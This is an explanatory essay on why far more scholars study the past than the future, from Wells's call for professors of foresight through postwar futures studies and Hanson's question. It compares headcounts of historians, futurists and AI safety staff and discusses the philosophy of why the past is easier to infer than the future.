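# Why so few researchers study the future of technology and so many study the past

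## Who first remarked on the imbalance

Universities employ tens of thousands of historians but very few people to study what the coming decades may bring. A scholar can spend a career on the steam engine or the printing press, but hardly anyone is employed to work out how inventions now in laboratories will affect people's lives. The academic field of futures studies, which has its own journals and degrees, examines possible, probable and preferable futures. For example, a seminar in the field might compare several ways a city could get its water in 2060. But the field is small compared with history, and people have been remarking on the difference for about a century.

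### Wells, 1902 and 1932

The novelist H. G. Wells approached the subject through psychology in *The Discovery of the Future*, a lecture he gave at the Royal Institution in London on 24 January 1902. The printed text (1913) opens by describing two types of mind. The "legal" mind judges things by what has already happened, such as precedents, treaties and promises, while the "creative" mind judges them by what will follow. If someone swears a solemn promise and then finds that keeping it will make another person suffer, a person with a legal mind would keep it and a person with a creative mind would break it. Wells thought most people would break it if the suffering were great but would waver more as the harm got smaller, because they use both methods without noticing that they differ.

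Wells thought people usually focus on the past rather than the future because it is easier to learn about. Anyone can remember useful facts without training, but imagination needs a grounding in cause and effect to learn anything about the future. Many people conclude that nobody can know anything about the future; one friend told Wells that knowing the future was like knowing which way a kitten will jump.

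Wells answered the friend with an example from geology. Until the nineteenth century, he argued, people knew the past only from memory and report, and knew nothing about times that had left no records. Then geologists asked what had caused familiar things such as odd-shaped stones and the bands in quarry walls, and reconstructed animals that no human had ever seen. Wells called the result the "inductive past". He argued that if people could reason from present objects back to their causes, they might also reason from present causes forward to their effects, "seeking for operating causes instead of for fossils", and arrive at an inductive future.

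Wells saw that people were the weak point in this argument. An astronomer can calculate the earth's orbit forwards as easily as backwards, but people surprise even their friends. Wells replied by comparing them to a cartload of sand, where nobody can predict where a given grain will land but anyone can predict the rough shape of the heap. He then raised the obvious objection that a Napoleon, unlike a grain of sand, can persuade others. He could answer only with a confession of faith that great men are just the instruments of larger forces, and that swapping Caesar and Napoleon at birth would have changed little. The Spectator (1902) singled out the Napoleon passage as bold, which is fair. Wells also conceded that if this faith were wrong, one could make only conditional prophecies, saying that if people do this, that will follow.

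In the lecture, Wells complained that no first-class mind had ever worked on the question, and asked what might happen if the laws of social development got as much attention as chemists had given to the laws of chemical combination. He made the comparison with historians thirty years later, in *Wanted – Professors of Foresight* (1932), a BBC talk that followed a programme on communications that November. Most of the talk survives in Papers Past's *Is It War?*, a page of a New Zealand newspaper from the following January. Wells told listeners that the world had thousands of history professors and hundreds of thousands of history students, but not one person anywhere with the full-time job of estimating what new inventions would lead to. "There isn't a single Professor of Foresight in the world," he said, and he wanted whole faculties of them.

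Foresight has since come to mean organised work on what may happen and how to prepare for it, whether or not that work yields predictions. A roads department that asked in 1902 what cheap cars would do to its roads, and widened a few of them, would have been practising it. The example is Wells's own. He said in the talk that the car was bound to get cheaper, take passengers and goods from the railways, spread the population out and clog the towns. It would also let a man commit a murder in Devonshire overnight and breakfast in London. Yet the country, he said, did nothing about its roads until they were choked, or about its railways until they were bankrupt, and its police had still not caught up with the motor bandit. According to a Reuter report of the talk, in the Dominion's *Grim Warning*, Wells added that people had "let consequence take us by surprise" and then tried their remedies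 too late.

Wells was speaking with thirty years' hindsight, which made it easy to say "bound to", but he had some right to the phrase. The historian of science Peter Bowler (2019), in *H. G. Wells and the Uncertainties of Progress*, notes that *Anticipations*, a book from the same years as the 1902 lecture, predicted that the electric train and the automobile would empty the great cities into suburbs. But Wells had also imagined everyone living in giant roofed-over cities, backed a gyroscopic monorail that never came into use, and not expected air travel to be common until 1950. Bowler takes the motor-car passage as an illustration of how difficult the consequences had been to foresee, whereas in the transcript Wells says the car "ought to have been anticipated". The difference matters because professors of foresight would have helped if people had merely neglected the problem, but might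 have done very little if it was too hard for anybody.

The talk also contains some forecasts, meaning claims about a future event, date or quantity that others can later check. Wells said that within half a century everybody would be, so to speak, "on call next door". This forecast has a deadline of 1982, though a careful forecaster would now add a probability.

### Futures studies after 1945

Within fifty years, something like the departments of foresight Wells wanted existed, though they grew more out of exile and the Cold War than out of concern about traffic. Ossip Flechtheim, a Jewish Marxist political scientist who had fled Nazi Germany, coined the word "futurology" in the United States in the 1940s. According to Dayé (2021), in *The Cultural Embedding of Foreknowledge in Modern Society*, Flechtheim held that people have a right to know what to expect, even if the knowledge frightens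 them. The historian Jenny Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, describes his futurology as a more systematic kind of utopian thinking. He did not intend it as a science of prediction.

RAND, a research organisation that the US Air Force set up after the war, specialised in prediction. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer first tried its best-known technique, the Delphi method, around 1950, and a 1964 study by Helmer and Theodore Gordon made it famous. The researchers sent a questionnaire to a panel of experts, more than a hundred of them in the 1964 study, and asked how probable certain developments were and when they might happen. They then told the panel the majority view, invited the experts to revise their answers, and repeated the process until opinions converged. The 1964 questions covered nuclear war, mining on the moon and computers becoming the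 most significant form of intelligence. A quarter of the panel called nuclear war highly probable. Andersson points out that the method treated agreement as accuracy, though experts can agree and be wrong. Helmer, however, promised that the new theory of prediction would let people handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry".

RAND also exported the scenario, a detailed description of one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely. Herman Kahn wrote scenarios of nuclear war there to expose military planners' assumptions. In the late 1960s a group at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted the technique and considered, among other possibilities, an interruption of oil from the Middle East. Rejeski and Olson, in *Has Futurism Failed?*, credit the exercise with persuading Shell to diversify its sources before the embargo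 of 1973–74. Such scenarios are close to the conditional prophecy that Wells had offered as a fallback in 1902.

By then, studying the future had become popular. Alvin Toffler's collection *The Futurists* (1972) introduced twenty-three leading figures to the general public, which irritated some colleagues who found Toffler sensationalist. American colleges set up dozens of courses and a number of degrees. By 1975, the US Congressional Research Service had a Futures Research Group of five analysts. President Carter commissioned *The Global 2000 Report* on population, resources and the environment in 1977, and it sold 1.5 million copies.

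The people involved agreed on very little. Andersson (2018), in *The Future of the World*, calls them a "motley crew" of Cold War warriors, nuclear scientists, journalists and peace activists. Some wanted a closed science of probabilities. Others thought the future was open, and that treating it as predictable gave generals and corporations control over it. Toward the end of the 1960s, these critics adopted the name "futures studies", choosing the plural on principle. When futurists met in Bucharest in 1972 to found a world federation, a Communist Party representative objected to the "s" because the party recognised only one future. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* still explains the term by saying that many futures are possible and that people's own aims and efforts help to decide among them.

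Rejeski and Olson date the peak of American futures research to 1980, after which it declined fairly quickly. Critics could point to failed predictions, such as the leisure society that automation was supposed to bring, and to studies whose conclusions matched their authors' politics. The Reagan administration saw little value in any public planning. Several of the field's founders, who had first become known in other disciplines, died without successors of the same standing. Congress lost its futures group in the early 1980s, and in 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on new technologies. Michael Marien, who edited the main review of the literature, estimated in the 2000s that about half as many works on the future were being published as in the mid-1970s.

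This account covers only the United States, and it is incomplete even there. Over the same years, Britain, Germany, Norway, Kenya and others launched national foresight exercises, and large companies continued to plan with scenarios. Wells's complaint no longer quite held, because the world now had a few professors of foresight, and the question had become why there were so few. Historians paid little attention to the futurists, too. Andersson found in 2012 that scholars had left the futurists' archives almost entirely unexplored, and Andersson had to recover some of the papers from garages.

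### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, described the imbalance in its current form on a blog, beginning with a complaint about the press. In *Alas Amateur Futurism*, Hanson (2006) observed that when magazines want to know about the future, they ask famous scientists, public intellectuals, people with gadgets to sell and people with causes to advance, but not analysts who spend much of their time on the question. Hanson rejected the excuse that the data always come too late for disciplined work, because he had seen plenty of such work.

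Hanson then raised the general question on Overcoming Bias in October 2007. (The date is inferred from the comments, one of which compares the events of 1507 with those of 2507, while a later one mentions the exchange "of last october".) Hanson first set aside the many academics who, like most physicists, study truths that hold at all times. Among those who focus on a particular time other than their own, far more choose the past. Hanson granted that historians have more data, but argued that scholars often leave dull subjects with plenty of data for harder and more interesting ones, and that present decisions can affect the future but not the past. Hanson also thought futurists would have plenty to do. They could work out many scenarios in little detail, where historians work out a few in great detail, and could search other fields for clues as historians do. Hanson's tentative explanation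 was that outsiders find claims about the future harder to judge.

Readers mostly disagreed with one another about the reason for the imbalance. One said the future has left no documents to study. Another said futurism has no accepted method, so beginners don't know where to start, whereas beginners in history know to go to the archive. A psychologist and historian said some people just find the early Greeks interesting. In the Overcoming Bias comments, Hanson remarked that it was odd for almost everyone to find the imbalance obvious yet give widely differing reasons for it.

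Hanson returned to the point in *The age of em* (2016), writing that people put far more effort into studying the past than the future, "even though we can't change the past." The book is about a world run by "ems", which Wescott, in a magazine profile, describes as emulations made by scanning particular human brains and uploading them to computers. An economy of ems would be one example of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker, has since made the narrower complaint that no field of experts exists to say when such AI might come.

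### Three claims in one remark

That "even though" turns an observation into a reproach, and Wells does the same more quickly in his talk. There are three claims here, and a person can accept one without the others: that few people study the future, that this needs explaining, and that it is a mistake.

Whether few people study the future depends on who counts as studying it. Wells counted only people who work full-time on the consequences of inventions, which would exclude a demographer projecting the population of 2080. Hanson's test includes the demographer but excludes the planners at Shell, because they are not academics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has counted publications instead of people.

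An imbalance can be real without being puzzling. Wells in 1902 thought the dominance of the past had a "perfectly obvious" cause, and most of Hanson's readers also thought the cause was obvious, but it matters which cause they had in mind. If the future offers no evidence to work on, more academic posts would produce more futurists but no more knowledge. If the evidence exists but readers can't tell good work from bad, the problem is how the work is judged, which somebody might be able to fix.

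Anyone who calls the imbalance a mistake must also believe that more study of the future would turn up something true and useful, and that the next scholar would do more good there than in history. The fact that nobody can change the past supports neither belief, because people study the past partly to find out what tends to happen next, as an actuary does with old records of deaths. Wells himself proposed turning historical and economic study toward the future, not abandoning it. The choked roads count against the universities only if somebody in 1902 could have foreseen the traffic and somebody else would have been willing to spend money because of that forecast. Rejeski and Olson say that at Shell, writing the scenarios was perhaps the easiest part, and that the executives were slow to be persuaded.

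## Counting the people who study the past and the future

The claim that few people study the future is the easiest of the three to check, because it takes only some arithmetic and a definition of who counts, though the definition is the harder part. Historians outnumber people who study the future by about ten to one if the count includes business consultants and people who test chatbots, and by several hundred to one if it doesn't.

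### Who counts

Academics pass Hanson's test if they focus on a particular time other than their own. Some commenters on Overcoming Bias thought nobody could pass by studying the future. One argued that you can't study something that doesn't exist, only look at current data and make predictions. Another thought historians were in a similar position, because they study documents and artefacts and devise the story that best explains them. Hanson answered that all available data are in the present, and that one could say the past exists no more than the future does.

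To count these researchers, we can classify them by the period they ask about. A medievalist reading a charter is looking at parchment that exists today, but is a student of the past because the question is about 1215. By the same rule, someone who reads today's patents to work out what factories will be like in 2050 is a student of the future.

A student of the past is someone whose paid work is mainly to find out or teach what happened at a particular earlier time. For a student of the future, that work is mainly to work out or teach what will or could happen at a particular later time. We include what "could" happen so as to count people who write scenarios without saying how likely they are. The work must "mainly" be of this kind because almost everyone makes some forecasts, for example when booking a holiday for next summer.

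Archaeologists clearly study the past, but a count of history teachers will miss most of them because they usually work in other departments. Cosmologists are harder to classify. One who reconstructs the first minutes of the universe studies a particular past time, and one who calculates when the sun will overheat the earth studies a particular future time, but neither is much help with questions about the next fifty years. Most cosmologists look for laws that hold at all times, and Hanson would put them with the physicists.

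Climate modellers can run much the same program for the last ice age and for 2100. A modeller whose job is to predict how warm 2100 will be studies the long-range future, meaning ten years or more ahead. So does a demographer who makes projections for 2080, but not one who spends the year correcting the last census. Economic forecasters also study the future, but mostly the next few quarters. Wells's stricter test would exclude all of these people.

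An engineer who designs a chip for sale in three years has to guess what the factory will be able to make by then and what customers will want to run. Those guesses may well be better informed than a futurist's, but they are only a means to designing the chip. If the engineer counts as studying the future, then detectives, auditors, air-crash investigators and negligence lawyers should count as studying the past, since they also have to establish what happened before they can do something else. Counting such people for the future but not for the past would make the imbalance look much smaller, which would be misleading.

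AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is the hard-to-classify field that most affects the count. Many people enter it because they worry about systems that nobody has built yet, but much of the daily work consists of testing existing systems or taking them apart to see how they work. A person who checks whether this year's model deceives its users is studying the present, even if concern about the future motivates the work.

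### The historians

The American Historical Association (2026) cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that 19,860 people taught history at two- and four-year colleges in 2024, fewer than a decade earlier. The estimate counts full-time and part-time staff together and includes people who teach history outside history departments. The Association's own directory shows 8,210 full-time faculty in 2025, but that figure covers only the 546 departments it has listed continuously since 2000.

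A survey for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *History Departments* found 17,870 full- and part-time faculty in the fall of 2023, which falls between those two figures. They worked in about 1,259 departments that award history degrees, including 187 that award PhDs. The average department had fourteen faculty members and the median had ten.

These are counts of teachers, and teaching takes time away from research. The Academy found that full-time historians with tenure or on the tenure track taught an average of 50 undergraduates that fall, while full-time historians off the tenure track taught an average of 139. The second group probably has little time for archival research.

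About 67% of the faculty, or some 12,000 people, had tenure or were on the tenure track. If each of them spent two-fifths of the working year on research and the other faculty spent none, American history departments would supply the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time researchers, roughly a quarter of the Bureau's headline number. The two-fifths is an assumption and may be too high for professors at small colleges, but comparing history teachers with full-time researchers requires a correction of about this size.

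The figures also leave people out. The American Historical Association notes that history PhDs often take jobs in area, ethnic and cultural studies, a category with 11,430 faculty, though there are no data on how many of those posts they fill. The figures also omit museum curators, most archaeologists and all historians who work outside the United States, who are probably the largest group left out.

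### The futurists

Nobody seems to publish a headcount of academic futurists, so this section counts degree programmes instead. The futurist Ross Dawson's *Foresight and Futures Studies Degrees and Programs Worldwide*, updated in September 2026, lists eleven doctorates. Four belong to units devoted to the subject, at Stellenbosch in South Africa, Turku in Finland, KAIST in South Korea and Kerala in India. The rest are specialisations within management, political science, education or design. It also lists twenty master's programmes but no undergraduate degrees.

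The list is generous, since it includes a doctorate at the University of Technology Sydney that is more about sustainability than foresight methods, and one at Regent University in Virginia that trains leaders rather than researchers. Ross Dawson's *The state of futures and foresight tertiary education globally* (2018), an earlier count on the same site, also found eleven doctorates and twenty master's degrees. The total is therefore the same as it was eight years ago, although some programmes have opened and others have closed.

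The eleven doctoral programmes would employ about 150 people to work on the future if each had fourteen, as many as the average American history department has working on the past. This is a rough ceiling. Most programmes surely have fewer, since a specialisation within a management school may depend on one or two professors.

Outside the universities, the Association of Professional Futurists has more than 600 members from 60 countries, including consultants, corporate and government planners, educators and students. By comparison, American history departments admitted about 990 new doctoral students in the fall of 2023 alone. The association's membership is only a rough measure of how many people study the future, because members don't have to do research and many futurists may never join. A consultant who spends two days helping a bank write scenarios is doing foresight, but the bank is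 unlikely to publish the results.

### AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most useful count of people in AI safety. It gives a 2025 total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, a measure in which two half-time workers count as one. About 600 are in technical research and about 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022.

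To get these numbers, the author listed organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and then made "an intuitive guess". Readers suspected the guesses were low. One thought Google DeepMind had more than 40 safety researchers, while the list has 30. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years had all gone up since the previous edition, because groups that had existed for years kept coming to light. That reader calculated that the current total might be too low by a half or more.

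In March 2026, a Bloomberg columnist asked the leading AI companies how many people they had working on safety, but they declined to say. According to the column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. This count partly updates the 2025 list, which has only 105 people at the first three companies and none at xAI.

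Replacing the 105 with Glass.ai's figure would raise the world total to about 1,370. Part of that rise comes from Glass.ai's wider definition, which includes people who work on security or on keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis, as well as outsiders who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimate too low, but gave no figures of their own.

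Counting authors instead of jobs gives a very different answer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and then a language model to search for papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and found 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. That is slightly more than the number of people who teach history in American colleges, but it doesn't show that the imbalance has gone. Nearly half the papers are purely about ethics, and a student who ran one experiment for one paper counts as much as someone who has worked on nothing else for ten years.

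The number of papers depends just as heavily on the definition. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), a team at Georgetown University put AI safety at 2% of all AI research. That still came to some 30,000 papers in five years, because the team used a broad definition that included subjects such as bias. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers a set of machine-learning and ethics venues, found far fewer safety papers, though the number grew quickly, from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

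### Three ratios and their faults

The figures that people are most likely to set side by side give these ratios:

| Comparison | Past | Future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral programmes | 187 in the US | 11 worldwide | 17 to 1 |
| History teachers and professional futurists | 19,860 in the US | 600 worldwide | 33 to 1 |
| History teachers and AI safety staff | 19,860 in the US | 1,100 FTEs worldwide | 18 to 1 |

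These figures all compare one country's historians with the whole world's futurists or safety staff, so they understate the imbalance. For doctoral programmes, we can correct this by counting only those in the United States. Two of the eleven futures programmes are there: Regent's professional doctorate and a specialisation in alternative futures within the University of Hawaii's political science department. Only Hawaii's is a research doctorate, so the ratio of history to futures programmes among American research doctorates is 187 to 1. No American university on Dawson's list has a dedicated unit that awards a doctorate in futures studies.

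The comparison with professional futurists also fails to separate research from teaching and consulting. Counting only the time historians spend on research reduces their number from 19,860 to about 4,800 and the ratio to 8 to 1. But this treats all 600 futurists as full-time researchers, and many of them are consultants or students. If they too spend a quarter of their time on research, the ratio goes back to 32 to 1. Nobody knows the right fraction for either group. The 33 to 1 ratio is tolerable mainly because counting all of the historians' time raises it, while counting all of the futurists' time lowers it.

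The ratio for AI safety is the least informative of the three, because most of the 1,100 people counted don't forecast anything. Among the largest entries on the list are the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 people who evaluate models and another 25 in governance, and the European AI Office, with 50 in governance. Anthropic is listed with 40 people in interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a model. This work may matter a great deal to how the future turns out, but most of it isn't the study of the future.

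### Who forecasts AI full time

The same list can be used to estimate how many people forecast AI for a living. The only organisation it categorises as forecasting is Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI and has 25 FTEs across the technical and non-technical tables. Four other groups plausibly belong with it: Forethought with 8, the AI Futures Project with 5, the Transformative Futures Institute with 4 and AI Impacts with 3. Together they have 45, or about 4% of the AI safety field. The AI Futures Project is the same size as the Congressional Research Service's futures group was in 1975.

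Even 45 is too high as a count of forecasters at those five groups. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, its staff page, lists software engineers, a product designer and people who look after finance and hiring, alongside the researchers. Every research group needs such people, and history departments have administrators too, but the history figures count only faculty. If half of Epoch's staff are researchers, the total drops to a little over 30. (The jobs site behind Built In Colorado's *Epoch AI* gives the company 30 employees, not 25, which makes little difference.)

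Not all of their work is long-range, either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote his best-known early forecast in 2021, a scenario covering 2022 to 2026. Five years is a long time in AI, but a strict ten-year rule would exclude this forecast.

The list doesn't identify people who forecast AI inside companies or governments, or the professors and grant-makers who do it part-time. The world has the equivalent of about 100 full-time AI forecasters if these people amount to twice as many full-time workers as the named groups have, and about 30 if they amount to very few. The multiplier is a guess, but it would have to be ten times too low for there to be as many forecasters as people in AI safety as a whole.

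### Counting papers instead

Bostrom's much-repeated comparison counts academic papers rather than job titles. It concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For a chart in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, in August 2012 for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". The search found about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction, which came last. Bostrom thought it striking that the subject got so little attention "compared to other topics that are less important".

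*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, repeated the search in March 2020. Scopus then had 100 papers for "human extinction" and 2,103 for "dung beetles". Both counts had at least doubled, and the ratio was still about twenty to one. But the chapter also searched for other terms and found 7,166 papers on genocide. In JSTOR, a database mainly of the humanities and social sciences, "human extinction" brought up 66,809 results, more than genocide did. The chapter concluded that Bostrom had found little research because his search terms were too narrow, and that they were narrow because they came from a definition of existential risk that leaves out genocide.

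The JSTOR number is less damaging than it looks. It is almost exactly half of the 134,089 results the critics got for "extinction" alone, which suggests that the search picked up any text containing both words, such as an article that blames human settlement for the extinction of frogs. When the critics searched for "existential risk", both databases returned only a little over 100 results. Most scholars of genocide presumably study genocides that have happened, so counting them would mainly add to the number of people who study the past.

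The critics are right, however, that the choice of search terms can decide the result. An entomologist writing about dung beetles almost has to use the phrase, but a physicist could study nuclear winter for a whole career without writing "human extinction". Bostrom concedes in a note that much academic work bears on individual existential risks, and that work on such risks as a whole is rare. A keyword count can show that few people work under a particular label, and repeating it in the same database can show whether their number is growing. *Democratising Risk* describes the field of existential risk studies as still relatively small but much larger than ten years earlier, which fits the doubling in Scopus.

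The chart compares the wrong things for Hanson's purpose, because people who study dung beetles or zinc oxalate are mostly looking for truths that hold at any time, and Hanson excluded such people at the start. The chart is evidence that scholars don't divide their attention according to what is at stake, but it doesn't show whether they prefer to study the past.

### Narrow, middle and broad

A narrow definition of people who study the future of technology includes only those who forecast AI full time. There are 19,860 history teachers in the United States and 45 full-time AI forecasters at the named groups, a ratio of about 440 to 1. Counting only the time the historians spend on research reduces the ratio to about 107 to 1. Both ratios exaggerate the gap because they compare forecasters of one technology with historians of all periods and subjects. Historians of the steam engine would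 be a fairer match for AI forecasters, but the history figures don't count them separately.

A middle definition counts everyone whose profession is studying the future itself, whichever part of it. The 600 professional futurists and the 45 people at the AI groups make 645, and the ratio of people who study the past to people who study the future is 31 to 1.

A broad definition adds the rest of the AI safety field, for a total of 1,700 and a ratio of about 12 to 1, or 10 to 1 with the larger 2026 figure for the companies. However, most AI safety staff study present systems, and the total leaves out the climate modellers and demographers who study 2080 or 2100, because nobody has published a count of them. About 18,000 of them would bring the broad ratio down to one to one, and the world may well have that many. A fair comparison would then also have to include archaeologists and historians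 outside the United States. The modellers and demographers don't study Wells's question about what new inventions will lead to, so the ratio for that question remains at least 30 to 1.

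## What evidence there can be about the future

The commonest explanation of the imbalance is that historians have something to study and futurists do not. As an argument, it runs:

1. To study a period, people need evidence about it.
2. The past has left evidence, but the future has not.
3. Therefore nobody can study the future.

It is hard to dispute that research needs evidence, as long as indirect evidence counts. It has to count, because nobody alive has seen Julius Caesar, and requiring direct observation would rule out most historical research. The argument against studying the future therefore depends on the claim that there is no evidence about it.

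Several commenters on Hanson's 2007 post argued that there is less evidence about the future than about the past. One said that historians work closely with real documents, even when they ask how the First World War might have gone differently. The same commenter thought an aspiring expert on the future could do little more than study old predictions or markets where people bet on events. Another compared the years 1507 and 2507 and said there were no data points for 2507.

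Hanson replied that all available data lie in the present. If so, nobody has data points in 1507 either, and the useful comparison is between how much people can infer from present objects about earlier times and about later ones. A surviving letter may establish where its writer was on a particular day in 1507, but no present object will establish where anybody will be in 2507.

### Why the past is easier to infer

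A trace is a present object or record, such as a document or fossil, from which someone can infer a past event. The philosopher Carol Cleland (2001) gives the example of a volcano in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method*. An eruption throws out ash, pumice, basalt and clouds of gas. A geologist can infer that the eruption happened from a tiny part of this material, and many other tiny parts would do equally well. Predicting an eruption is much harder, because the eruption depends on many conditions, some of them unknown, and won't happen if any of them is missing.

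Suppose a geologist digs a trench some way from a mountain and finds a layer of ash. Wind or water might have brought the ash from somewhere else, so the geologist digs more trenches and finds that the layer gets thicker toward the mountain, where the slopes hold pumice of the same composition. If each of these three finds had an independent one in ten chance of turning up without an eruption, all three would turn up without one only once in a thousand times. If a farmer had ploughed up the first trench, little evidence would have been lost, because the geologist could have dug another.

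Suppose the geologist had visited the mountain a year before it erupted and noticed small earthquakes and swelling ground. For an eruption to follow, the magma has to keep rising, the pressure has to build faster than the gas leaks away, and the rock above has to break. There are other conditions too, perhaps including some nobody knows about. If there were ten conditions, each independent and 90% likely (these numbers are invented), the chance of an eruption would be only about 35%. Each new trace of a past eruption makes the geologist more confident that it happened, whereas each further condition is another way for a future eruption not to happen. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, suspects that Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, could express this difference, but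 does not work this out.

Cleland took the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1979 called it the asymmetry of overdetermination. Later facts overdetermine an event if several separate sets of them would each be enough, given the laws of nature, to establish that it happened. Lewis thought later facts overdetermine almost every event many times over. Earlier facts seldom overdetermine an event, and then only mildly, as when two bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment.

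Lewis imagined that President Nixon pressed the nuclear button but the signal failed in the wire, so no war followed. Nixon's fingerprint would still be on the button, the click would be on tape, the gin bottle would be emptier and the wire slightly warmer. Anyone trying to hide what had happened would have to remove each of these traces separately, along with the light that had already left through the window. Cleland makes the same point about the perfect crime. A murderer has to wipe away every footprint separately, but could have prevented the crime just by not firing the gun. The future is hard to predict because such small changes can alter it.

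Wells hoped that people could study the future as geologists study the past. But a geologist can do without most of the fossils, while a forecaster who misses one important cause may get the whole forecast wrong. This is a better objection to Wells than the friend's remark about the kitten.

### How far the asymmetry goes

Nobody has settled what in physics produces the asymmetry. Some philosophers trace it to the second law of thermodynamics, which says that things tend to become more disordered, as when a window breaks and never reassembles itself. Others point to the way waves spread outward, like ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. Lewis admitted that he didn't know how the asymmetry was connected with entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that Lewis's wider theory,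 about what would have happened if things had gone differently, fails for many ordinary irreversible processes, and that this failure helps explain the connection. Cleland allows that a few traces may only make a past event highly probable, but historians rarely ask for more, so they don't need the strict version of the asymmetry.

The philosopher Derek Turner raises a more practical objection in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005). He argues that the traces of an event may be enough to determine what happened even if no one can tell what it was. For example, the light from Nixon's window is a perfect record, but no historian will ever catch it. Cleland grants that traces fade and can disappear, and that some events may leave none.

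The debate over what killed the dinosaurs shows that historical evidence can go unnoticed for a long time and still eventually settle a great deal. Before 1980, scientists had blamed disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid, among other things. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found about thirty times the normal concentration of iridium, a metal rare at the earth's surface, in the layer of rock from that time. The plausible sources of the iridium were volcanoes and an asteroid. Other researchers found quartz with a kind of damage that occurs only at asteroid craters and the sites of nuclear explosions, which convinced most geologists that an asteroid had hit the earth. Palaeontologists accepted that the impact had caused the extinction only after studies of ammonites, which left far more fossils than dinosaurs, showed that species had died out quickly and all over the world.

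Historians can find new evidence about the past when instruments improve or someone discovers an unopened box of letters. The iridium that the Alvarez team studied had been in the rock for 65 million years, but it made up only about ten parts in a billion, so the team had to irradiate samples in a nuclear reactor to detect it. For forecasters, better instruments will only measure the present more exactly, and some of the causes of what happens in 2050 don't exist yet.

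### Popper's argument

The asymmetry of traces makes prediction difficult. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, thought that some of it was impossible, and gave the reason in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper used "historicism" for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to find laws or patterns in history and to work out from them where it must go next. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the argument, which in substance is:

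1. The growth of knowledge has a strong effect on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course that history will take.
4. So there can be no theory of history that allows predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails, because it needs such a theory.

Few people would deny that knowledge affects history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of antibiotics, whose enormous effects nobody could have foreseen before their discovery. But new knowledge affects some things much more than others. It will have little effect on how many people turn thirty in 2046, because they were all born by 2016 and most of them will live to thirty whatever anyone discovers.

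Popper thought it almost self-evident that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." For example, if someone in 1957 had understood exactly how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of what was known in 1957. He conceded that this was not a logical proof and offered a separate, more formal one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the formal argument concludes that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, and he inferred that no society can scientifically predict what it will later know.

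Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery before anyone makes it, but people can often expect a discovery without knowing its content. A government that pays for vaccine research may reasonably expect somebody to find a vaccine within ten years, even though nobody yet knows the recipe. Scientists sometimes know much more about a discovery in advance. In the nineteenth century, Adams and Leverrier used Newton's mechanics to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and Galle then found Neptune. In the 1960s, Robert Dicke's team at Princeton worked out that if the universe began with a big bang, faint microwave radiation should still fill it, and Wilson and Penzias discovered that radiation. Popper could fairly reply that the existing theory already contained most of the discovery in these two cases, but that reply is weaker for the vaccine.

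Some good examples support the inference that history is unpredictable because future knowledge is. Malthus predicted that population growth and limits on food would cause mass starvation, and was wrong partly because people learned to grow much more food. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to bring capitalism down and change their practices to prevent it. Marx's published forecast thus added to the knowledge that the outcome depended on. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, thinks Popper misrepresented Marx but agrees in *Revisiting Popper* (2009) that sociology and economics have no general theories that could predict large historical changes.

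But Popper quickly limited this conclusion. His argument applies to historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them, and he said it was compatible with predicting that certain things will happen under certain conditions. This leaves plenty for futurists to do. The futurists who had insisted on the "s" in "futures" were on Popper's side, and his real opponents were people like the Communist Party representative in Bucharest who objected to it.

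### What the argument leaves open

Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Most predictions in the natural sciences are conditional. An astronomer can prophesy an eclipse only because the solar system is, in Popper's words, "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", which human society is not. Economists can still make conditional predictions. McDonough's example is that, barring catastrophes, a precisely specified tax cut would make the American economy grow by 2–3% over the next twelve months. McDonough would trust such a forecast for a few years at most. A scenario makes a weaker claim, because its author needn't say how likely the starting conditions are.

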